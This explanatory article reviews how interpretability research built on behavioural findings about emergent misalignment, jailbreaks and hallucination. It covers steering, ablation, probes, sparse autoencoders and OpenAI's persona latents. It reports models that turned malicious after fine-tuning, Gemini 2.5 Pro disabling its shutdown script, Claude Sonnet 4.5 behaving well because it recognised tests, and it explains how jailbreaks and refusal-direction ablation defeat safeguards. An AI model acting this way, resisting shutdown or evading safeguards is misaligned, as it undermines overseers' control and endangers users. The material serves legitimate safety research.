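# What Interpretability Added to Known Findings on Emergent Misalignment, Jailbreaks and Hallucination

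## What had testing already shown, and how do researchers look inside a model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using billions of numbers set during training. In black-box testing, researchers send the model prompts and read its output, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. In interpretability research, they also record or alter the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer.

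Interpretability researchers have offered internal explanations for three well-known faults of language models. In emergent misalignment, a model that is further trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to go along with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The third fault is a form of hallucination in which a model invents facts about a person, place or work that hardly appeared in its training data. Testers found all three behaviours before researchers explained them internally, so we can ask what the explanations added, but only if we have a fair record of what people had already worked out without them.

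### The order of events

The finding about obscure names is the oldest. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) linked a model's accuracy on a factual question to the number of training documents that mention the things named in the question and its answer. Two years later, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, reported an internal signal of whether a model can recall facts about a name. For jailbreaks, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt offered an explanation from behaviour alone in *Jailbroken* (2023), and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified an internal feature that controls refusal. The gap was shortest for emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, described it in early 2025, and within months Wang, Dupré la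 Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had traced it to internal features that track kinds of character.

| Date | Behaviour | Method | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Invented facts | Testing | *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* appears |
| July 2023 | Jailbreaks | Testing | Wei and colleagues propose two causes |
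| June 2024 | Jailbreaks | Internal | Arditi and colleagues report the refusal direction (NeurIPS 2024) |
| November 2024 | Invented facts | Internal | Ferrando and colleagues report entity recognition (ICLR 2025) |
| February 2025 | Emergent misalignment | Testing | Betley and colleagues post their paper (*Nature*, January 2026) |
| June 2025 | Emergent misalignment | Internal | Wang and colleagues report persona latents |

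### Emergent misalignment: an accident with insecure code

Betley's group was studying whether models can describe their own dispositions, not looking for malice, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers had fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small specialised dataset) to prefer risky gambles. It described its approach to decisions as "bold", although the data contained no words like "risk".

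Next, the researchers fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Nothing in the data marked the code as bad. When they asked the resulting model to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. When they asked it to rate its own alignment, roughly how well its aims fit human values, it answered 40, which made them suspicious. The model refused to give them a napalm recipe, but when they asked harmless questions, about its wishes or what to do when bored, it proposed enslaving humanity and taking expired medicine. The researchers made the discovery entirely by prompting the model and reading its answers.

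The figures usually quoted are in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for the published paper. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% comes from eight questions the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance was 6%, which is a better measure of how common the behaviour is.

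The controls matter more than the rate because they narrow down the cause. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, described them in a talk in April 2025. Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model fine-tuned on secure code showed no misalignment. A model fine-tuned on insecure code showed almost none if the user in the training data had asked for insecure code and given a reason, such as teaching. Insecure code alone therefore did not seem to be enough to cause misalignment, which appeared when the assistant in the training data gave it to a novice who had not asked for it, without disclosing that it was insecure. The team also fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. It behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones.

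Later, better prompts also revealed that the control with the stated reason can still produce misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the same "educational" data, showed the misalignment again when the test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

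Evans also offered an explanation, two months before OpenAI published one based on the model's internals. Writing insecure code for a trusting user is improbable behaviour for a well-meaning assistant and much more probable for a malicious one. Each training step therefore puts some pressure on the assistant to become slightly more malicious. Malice on coding prompts alone would be enough to fit the training data, but nothing in the data rewards good behaviour elsewhere, so nothing confines the change to coding. On this view, the assistant's persona shifts as a whole. This was a conjecture, and Evans had not measured any persona. But it shows that researchers could reach the idea of a persona change from behaviour alone, without the later work on internals.

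Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, with the largest rise, 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception. They then fine-tuned 12 open models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Only two showed the effect consistently across repeated training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports falls in alignment in all four models it tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models from Alibaba, which fits a pattern of larger models being more prone. But there is no clean size threshold, since Betley and colleagues had found the effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Testing had shown that the effect was real but varied between models. There was a plausible explanation for its cause, but no one had measured it.

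### Jailbreaks: a behavioural theory that made predictions

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users of the early releases of ChatGPT soon found prompts that got around this training. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why such prompts work. The first is competing objectives: a model is trained towards several goals, including following instructions and avoiding harm, and a prompt can bring these into conflict so that the model follows the wrong one. The second is mismatched generalization: a model acquires abilities from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers a narrower range and does not carry over to everything the model can do.

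Wei and colleagues used the two hypothesized failure modes to design new attacks, which they ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests, taken from the sets the developers had used to probe for weaknesses, and did better than existing jailbreaks. They concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem.

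*Jailbroken* explained known failures and then predicted new ones with a theory developed without looking inside a model, which is more than many internal explanations have done. The theory describes conflicts between training goals, but it does not explain what physically differs inside a model between a request it refuses and a disguised version that it answers.

### Invented facts: rarity predicts error

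By the end of 2022, researchers had good measurements of the link between how rare a fact is and how often models get it wrong. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* found that a model's accuracy on a question depends, causally as well as statistically, on how many relevant documents were in its training data. It also estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few relevant documents.

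*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a measure that was easier to obtain, the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article, and a new set of 14,000 questions that included many obscure subjects. GPT-3 got 35% of the questions right overall and the smaller GPT-Neo 20B got 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions the scores were 19% and 16%, so most of the larger model's advantage was on more popular subjects. Because popularity predicted failure, it also tested a system that looked up a document only when the subject was obscure. This rule required no knowledge of the model's internals, and it raised accuracy by up to 10% while halving the cost of running GPT-3.

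A model can fail to answer correctly without inventing anything, because it can also decline to answer. *FActScore* (2023) measured invention more directly by having models write short biographies, splitting each into single claims and checking them one by one. In every model tested, the share of true claims was lower for more obscure people. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), accuracy dropped from well-known to obscure subjects in both GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2-70B, but the rate of hallucination rose only in Llama. In GPT-4 it fell, apparently because the model more often said that it did not know. By August 2023, testing had therefore hinted at an internal signal by which a model may in some sense detect what it does not know and answer less confidently. Testing from outside could not show where such a signal might be, or why it worked in one model and failed in another.

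Hallucination has persisted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) opens with three popular models each confidently giving a different wrong title for one researcher's dissertation, and argues mathematically that the usual training objectives would produce errors even from flawless data. In autumn 2026, Giordano and Razniewski asked three models for facts about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait" (*Beyond Questions*, 2026). The prompt told the models to return an empty list for any subject they did not know. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of the 100, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek produced about 45 false statements for each subject it invented facts about, and GPT-5.4 about ten.

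### What there is to see inside

All the internal explanations start from a model's activations. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, and in a modern model it typically contains thousands of numbers.

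A layer does not replace the activation it receives; it adds to it. As Arditi and colleagues set out, each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, makes two additions. An attention component brings in information from the tokens up to and including the current one. A second component, a small network called an MLP, then works on the result at that token alone. If h is the activation entering a layer, the activation leaving it is

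h + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP).

This running total is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes back into it, and after the last layer the model converts the total at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Because information passes from layer to layer through this stream, it is the natural place for researchers to examine and alter the model's computation.

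### Directions, steering and ablation

An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in that space, so that a change in a text's sentiment or language, for example, moves the activation along a particular line. A direction r is an arrow of length 1, which can also be written as a list of numbers. The dot product r·h measures how far the activation h extends along r. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

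A simple way to find a candidate direction is to compare two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest. The researcher averages the activations over each set, subtracts one average from the other and scales the difference to length 1. This always yields a direction, whether or not the model uses it, so researchers test for use by changing the activations and watching the output.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

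h' = h + a r

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h' = h − (r·h) r

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses both operations in this form. In a two-dimensional example, let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and h = (5, 0). Then r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so the activation extends 3 units along r. Ablation subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves h' = (3.2, −2.4). The component along r is now 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, and the part of h at right angles to r is unchanged. Steering the original h with a = 2 gives (6.2, 1.6), which raises the component along r from 3 to 5.

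Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation sets each activation's component along r to exactly zero, so it changes some activations much more than others. Steering tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the model relies on the direction for that behaviour. Arditi and colleagues add a direction at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and every token, which prevents later layers from reintroducing it.

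The strength needed for steering varies between models because the size of their activations differs. Joad and colleagues needed a strength of 100 in one model and 2.5 in another to get a comparable effect. Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the activation they were altering. Steering that strong could disturb a model in many ways, so a change in behaviour afterwards proves little by itself. Good experiments therefore include a safeguard. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their steering with ten randomly chosen directions for comparison, and Wang and colleagues capped the strength at the point where 10% of the model's answers became incoherent.

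### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as whether the statement a model is reading is true. The simplest kind learns one direction and a cut-off, and predicts "true" when the activation extends past the cut-off along that direction. Probes take little compute and don't change the model's behaviour. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activation, and the model may never use it.

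A probe also finds only what its maker thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to avoid this limit. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) contrasts probing, which is supervised (it learns from labelled examples), with SAEs, which work without labels and break activations down into a large dictionary of parts. Each part is called a latent and has its own direction in activation space.

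The SAE is itself a small network with two steps. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues use, the first step computes a strength z for every latent from the activation h, and sets to zero any strength that falls below a learned threshold. The second step rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the latents' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant b:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Training minimises the squared difference between the rebuilt activation and the real one, plus a penalty for every latent whose strength is above zero. This penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, so only a few latents from a huge dictionary are active on any one token. Since each latent contributes its strength times its direction, turning a latent up or down amounts to steering along that direction.

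Researchers hope that parts chosen under this pressure will match concepts a person can recognise, but nothing in the training rewards clarity to humans. They label the latents after training. Wang and colleagues, whose autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million latents, collected and read the texts on which a latent was most active, and also had another model suggest descriptions. A name such as "toxic persona" is therefore an interpretation of a pattern of examples, and researchers use steering to test whether the latent affects behaviour in the way its name suggests.

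Researchers can use the same dictionary for model diffing, which means comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. They run both versions on the same prompts and look for the latents whose average strength changed most. This suits emergent misalignment well, because the puzzle there is how training on a few thousand lines of bad code changed the rest of the model.

Schreiber and Goldstein note that methods built on SAEs require access to a model's weights and new engineering work for each model. Black-box tests need only a way to send prompts, so outsiders can run them on the many commercial models whose weights are private.

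## When does an internal explanation add something to a behavioural finding?

An internal explanation can be accurate and still add nothing to what behavioural tests have already shown about a model. Researchers who say they have explained a behaviour may mean that they found an internal signal that accompanies it, that they can change the behaviour by changing the signal, that they can predict behaviour nobody has observed, or that they can fix a fault better than anyone could before. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

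| Achievement | What researchers must show | What they must beat |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a correlate | A signal in the activations rises and falls with the behaviour | Chance |
| Causal control | Changing the signal changes the behaviour, and the answers stay coherent | The same change along random directions |
| Predicting new behaviour | The explanation forecasts behaviour that nobody used to build it | The best forecast from prompts and outputs alone |
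| Enabling a better fix | A method based on the explanation reduces the fault at acceptable cost | The best fix that needs no access to internals |

Behavioural testers cannot find or edit a signal inside a model, so only interpretability researchers can establish internal correlates and causal control. But both groups can predict and repair a model's behaviour. An internal explanation therefore has predictive or corrective power only to the extent that it beats the behavioural baseline, which is the best forecast or remedy someone could produce without looking inside the model.

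Interpretability research aims to find more than correlates of a behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a model's mechanisms, as a search for explanations that are causal and falsifiable, among other conditions.

### A readable signal need not be a cause

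A probe can reach high accuracy for reasons that have little to do with how the model works. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe may memorise which words carry which label. Researchers check for this by training a probe on random labels for the same words. If it learns those nearly as well, high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about how the model works. To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, Elazar and colleagues removed the direction the probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

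Ghosh ran a test of this kind in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (November 2026). He asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, they judged 41 to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 to be true, compared with 3 to 6% normally. The readings of truth probes also shifted towards "true". This shift does not appear to explain most of the change in the answers, because removing the truth directions reduced the role's effect by only 0 to 13%. Another probe, at the position where the model produces its answer, correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect.

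Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit would account for 67 to 88% of the variation. This is consistent with the small causal effect, because the role can alter the probe's reading and the answer by separate routes. Ghosh is fairly confident of the result but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Ablation can also understate a direction's importance if later layers compensate for its removal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists this "self-repair" among the obstacles to interpreting causal experiments.

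In a similar experiment, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the parts of a truth probe that affect the model's answers. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. Then they ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" was to it. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings. Ablating latents in both top-200 lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating the same number of latents found only in the probe's list flipped 6% and mostly changed the probe's own reading. Ablating random latents flipped 1%.

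The gap was much smaller in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. The figures were then 12.2% for latents on both lists and 8.5% for those that only the probe relied on.

A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to where an intervention will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. The probe was informative throughout the first 16 layers and perfectly accurate at the layer where intervention had the largest effect. Its accuracy was not enough to identify that layer or predict whether an intervention there would succeed.

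### Control is not yet prediction

Researchers can also have causal control over a behaviour without being able to predict which signal will provide it. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two similar-looking features (dictionary units much like the latents of a sparse autoencoder). Both were active on text about the colour green and made words related to green more likely. When the team suppressed one, a model asked for the colour of grass answered "red". Suppressing the other made no difference.

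The team then looked at which later features each one fed into. The feature that had made no difference was connected to features for colour codes in programming. From this the team could make a small prediction, that the feature would matter if the model were asked for the code for green. When they tested this, suppressing the feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

To test how far the method generalises, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored the position of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so guessing would average 0.5. Given the texts on which each feature was most active, the usual basis for naming a feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promoted and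 its later connections improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups are thin evidence for the new method, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a feature's name to predict its effects.

Google DeepMind would count some kinds of control as prediction. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, ablating that direction should jailbreak the model. This is a proper test because the result could have contradicted the claim. But a theory built from prompts and answers doesn't cover edited activations, so there is no behavioural forecast to compare with. Such a result therefore belongs under causal control. Predictive power requires forecasting how a model behaves when its activations aren't edited, since that is how most people use it.

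### Fitting known data and predicting new data

Philosophers of science distinguish accommodation, in which a theory is built to fit known facts, from prediction, in which it is tested against facts that were not used to build it. Accommodation is easy when there are many candidates to choose from. If each of the 2.1 million latents in Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had a one in 10,000 chance of separating two sets of prompts by luck, about 210 would do so. A researcher can also choose the layer, the token position and the strength of steering, which gives more chances to fit the known results. A test is fair only if those choices could not have been adjusted to the data, so old data can still provide one if nobody used them to build the explanation.

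A sparse autoencoder can fit data well and still miss most of its true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

A prediction is harder the more the new data differ from the old. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe three things a probe can learn from its training examples. It can learn noise, which fails on any new example, a spurious correlation, which works only on new examples from the same source, or the true signal, which also works on examples from elsewhere. When they trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, one of the best latents for the task responded to question marks. Question marks separated the two sets because the harmless set contained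 questions and the harmful set was all instructions. A probe built on that latent would have passed a test on new examples from the same source without detecting harm.

After cleaning the data, they tested the probes on requests from other collections, wrapped in jailbreaks that were absent from training. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well, because a probe that uses a few clean concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns in the data. But in the results, published in March 2025, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations did better. It was almost perfect on the new requests, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Probes limited to one autoencoder latent could not fit the training data. Those with about 20 latents fitted it and passed the ordinary test, but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about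 half of the gap.

The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after this and similar results elsewhere. But the method that performed best also reads the model's activations, and it takes less compute. The experiment therefore counts against sparse autoencoders and somewhat in favour of this other internal method.

### Choosing a fair baseline

A new method can easily look good when compared with a weak alternative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) first thought that the autoencoders helped to spot badly labelled data and spurious correlations, then got similar results with simpler tools. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their informal account of the project, reports that they had wanted the autoencoders to outperform simpler methods, but that promising gains repeatedly disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong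 baseline.

Those comparisons were mostly between internal methods, but researchers do not always need to look inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where they explained and fixed a behaviour without examining any activations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two instructions it could not satisfy together. As this explanation predicted, the model always complied when the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute priority.

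A baseline can also be unfairly strong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models they had trained to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, while the detectors that used activations dropped sharply. But the researchers had confirmed that the models were lying by reading the same kind of reasoning, so the test favoured lies that a reader could catch. The result does not settle how the detectors would compare with the judge on a model whose written reasoning did not reveal its lies.

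Behavioural testing had already provided fairly good baselines for predicting all three faults: Evans's persona conjecture for emergent misalignment, the two failure modes in *Jailbroken* for jailbreaks, and the link between obscurity and error for hallucination. An internal explanation that predicts nothing beyond these baselines may still be true, but it has no predictive power in the sense used here.

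A successful forecast also does not guarantee a fix. Knowing that a model is about to invent the author of a book does not supply the real author's name. Intervening on a model's internals can change its answers without making them more accurate. The ablations by Tiwari and colleagues mostly pushed answers from "true" to "false", regardless of the facts, and the model's accuracy did not rise from its 40%. Researchers have to compare a proposed fix with better training data, a clearer prompt or a separate filter, and measure how much ability the model loses and how many more harmless requests it refuses.

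Sometimes a fix needs very little understanding. Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model recognised that it was being tested. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts, subtracted it, and found misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind also warns that side effects of the steering itself are hard to rule out in such work.

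### What should interpretability be for?

The sceptics doubt that the field will yield much by any of these measures. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) base their best argument on compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. The explanation must therefore leave out nearly everything, starting with the exceptions, where safety failures often occur. To support this, the article lists past disappointments. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and the parts it had identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call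 the returns so far "roughly nonexistent".

This is a strong argument against expecting to reverse-engineer a whole model, but a weaker one against the explanations discussed here. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and a refusal direction is such a pattern. Their argument does suggest that a simple explanation of refusal or persona should fail on unusual cases.

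Google DeepMind's team shares much of the disappointment but draws a different conclusion. It now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a long-term goal, and tries the simplest methods first. The best reason for this is that researchers can easily fool themselves. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, recalls that it spent the first half of 2024 improving its autoencoders' scores for reconstructing activations and learned little about whether they were useful. When the team tried the autoencoders on real tasks, they were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering worked better when the researchers already knew what concept they wanted. Anthropic's team has since moved towards near-term safety work as well, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

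Others think this gives up too much. A commenter on Google DeepMind's statement argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability and black-box methods by the same tasks. Interpretability has drawbacks that black-box methods avoid, so this selects the method that performs best on the task, which may not be the one that gives understanding. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some researchers should pursue it, but thinks too many already prefer it.

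The objection is stronger against a demand for fixes than against a demand for predictions. Newton's theory predicted the motions of planets long before anyone used it for spaceflight, and an internal explanation can likewise deserve credit for a correct prediction that nobody applies. A discovery may also be valuable because it shows that a method works. Google DeepMind values its own part in the entity-recognition research more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find unexpected things than for what it revealed about hallucination.

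## How do internal personas explain emergent misalignment?

Evans had suggested that training on insecure code makes a malicious assistant more probable, but he had not measured any such character. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one in GPT-4o's activations, in a paper later presented at ICLR 2026. People would describe the training task as "writing insecure code" and the result as "being evil", descriptions that have little in common. The team hoped that comparing activations before and after fine-tuning would show which concept the training had changed.

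The team first produced more examples of the effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. The team scored each model on 44 open-ended prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

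When fine-tuned, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment can't simply be the loss of safety training.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on residual-stream activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but not yet turned into a chat assistant. The activations came from about 136 billion tokens of pre-training documents. On each token, the autoencoder kept only the 64 strongest of its 2.1 million latents. The team used pre-training data because they guessed that the relevant concepts had formed before any fine-tuning. They then narrowed down the latents in five steps:

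1. For each latent, they measured how much its average strength on the 44 prompts increased after fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models (one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice), and kept the top 1,000. Each latent's rank became its name, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation in that layer, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
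4. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest within their 10% limit on incoherent answers. They kept the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment under this limit.
5. They labelled the ten from the texts that activated them most strongly.

The steering steps were essential, because none of the nine latents that increased more than latent #10 made the final list, while one that ranked 573rd did.

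The team then steered the misaligned models away from the ten latents, and misalignment fell. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering away from latent #10 removed almost all of the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but only part of it in the one trained on bad legal advice.

### What activates the ten latents

| Latent | OpenAI's label | Typical text |
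|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical advice that encourages reckless schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Reports of what someone said sarcastically |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction, comic questions and answers |
| #340 | "What not to do" | The opposite of common sense, told sarcastically |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction drawn from many series |
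| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration of mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down serious events |
| #269 | Scathing review | Hostile reviews of entertainment |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. In web text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people. Those quoted in OpenAI's examples include German airmen laughing about their attacks in the Second World War, a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction and a man boasting about how he seduces women. When the team steered GPT-4o towards this latent and prompted it to make one wish, the model's response was a wish for unlimited control over the lives of all people.

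In chat data, the latent is especially active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones. The latent's peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing, and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93. Those other jailbreaks also seek harmful content, for example by presenting the request as historical research, so the second score suggests that the latent tracks the kind of speaker more than harmful content in general.

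Three of the other latents (#89, #31 and #55) activate on sarcasm, and in chat data they activate most on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant. Their directions are more similar to each other than those of random latents, but they are not duplicates.

The written reasoning of some models provided similar evidence without an autoencoder. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's outputs instead of showing it answers to copy, to train OpenAI's o3-mini to give bad advice or insecure code. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning, while the retrained models sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Black-box testing could therefore have suggested a persona change in a reasoning model. GPT-4o does not write such reasoning, so examining its activations was more useful.

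### Why different latents produce different misbehaviour

Emergently misaligned models misbehave in different ways depending on their training data. On a wider set of 179 prompts, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong answers recommended fewer illegal acts than those trained on obviously wrong ones.

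The latents also differ in their effects. Steering towards the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. Steering towards #31, a sarcasm latent, did produce factual errors, plausibly because the latents represent different kinds of speaker. A villain in a story urges people to commit crimes but may have the facts right, whereas a sarcastic adviser says false things without meaning them.

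The training data affect which latents become more active. Obviously wrong advice increased the activity of #31 and #55, while subtly wrong advice increased that of #249, the understatement latent. The models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more satirical or absurd answers, as expected, since #55 has the strongest effect on such answers. But this comparison used only one training run per dataset, and no model's mix of misbehaviour matched the mix associated with any single latent. Wang and colleagues suggest that understanding how the latents combine may require tracing circuits, the connected parts of a model that together carry out a computation.

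### The causal story, link by link

The full explanation extends Evans's conjecture back to pre-training, when a model learns to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens a toxic or sarcastic character, because that makes the answers easier to predict. The character has traits besides giving bad advice about cars, and these also appear when the user asks about something else.

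OpenAI uses this explanation to pose a question for anyone planning to fine-tune a model: what sort of person would be good at this task, and how would that person behave elsewhere? Wang and colleagues could test parts of the explanation, which Evans could not do.

| Link | Evidence from Wang and colleagues | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns bad characters in pre-training | Latents trained on the base model respond to such characters | Inferred; nobody retrained GPT-4o without those texts |
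| A bad character makes the bad answers more probable | Steering towards #10 made every set of wrong advice easier to predict, and almost every set of correct advice harder | Tested |
| Fine-tuning strengthens the character for this reason | #10 rose in every emergently misaligned model they examined | They measured the rise but inferred the reason |
| The stronger character causes broad misbehaviour | Steering towards #10 caused misalignment, and steering away reduced it | Tested |
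| The traits arrive together because they belong to one character | The activating texts and the steered answers look alike | Inferred |

The evidence for the second link is the most impressive because it connects the latent to the training process. Wang and colleagues changed only GPT-4o's activations along the latent's direction, then measured the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the training answers a higher probability. The loss on the wrong advice fell, so strengthening this latent is one way fine-tuning could reduce the loss. But fine-tuning may not have strengthened it directly, because other changes inside the model could have raised it as a side effect. They describe this part of the mechanism as unclear.

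Steering is also limited evidence for the fourth link. OpenAI compares it to a "blunt instrument", because steering strongly enough to cause misalignment also makes some answers incoherent or cuts them short. Steering away from a latent can push activations back further than fine-tuning had moved them, so misalignment may disappear even if the latent was only one of several causes.

### The assistant persona that fades

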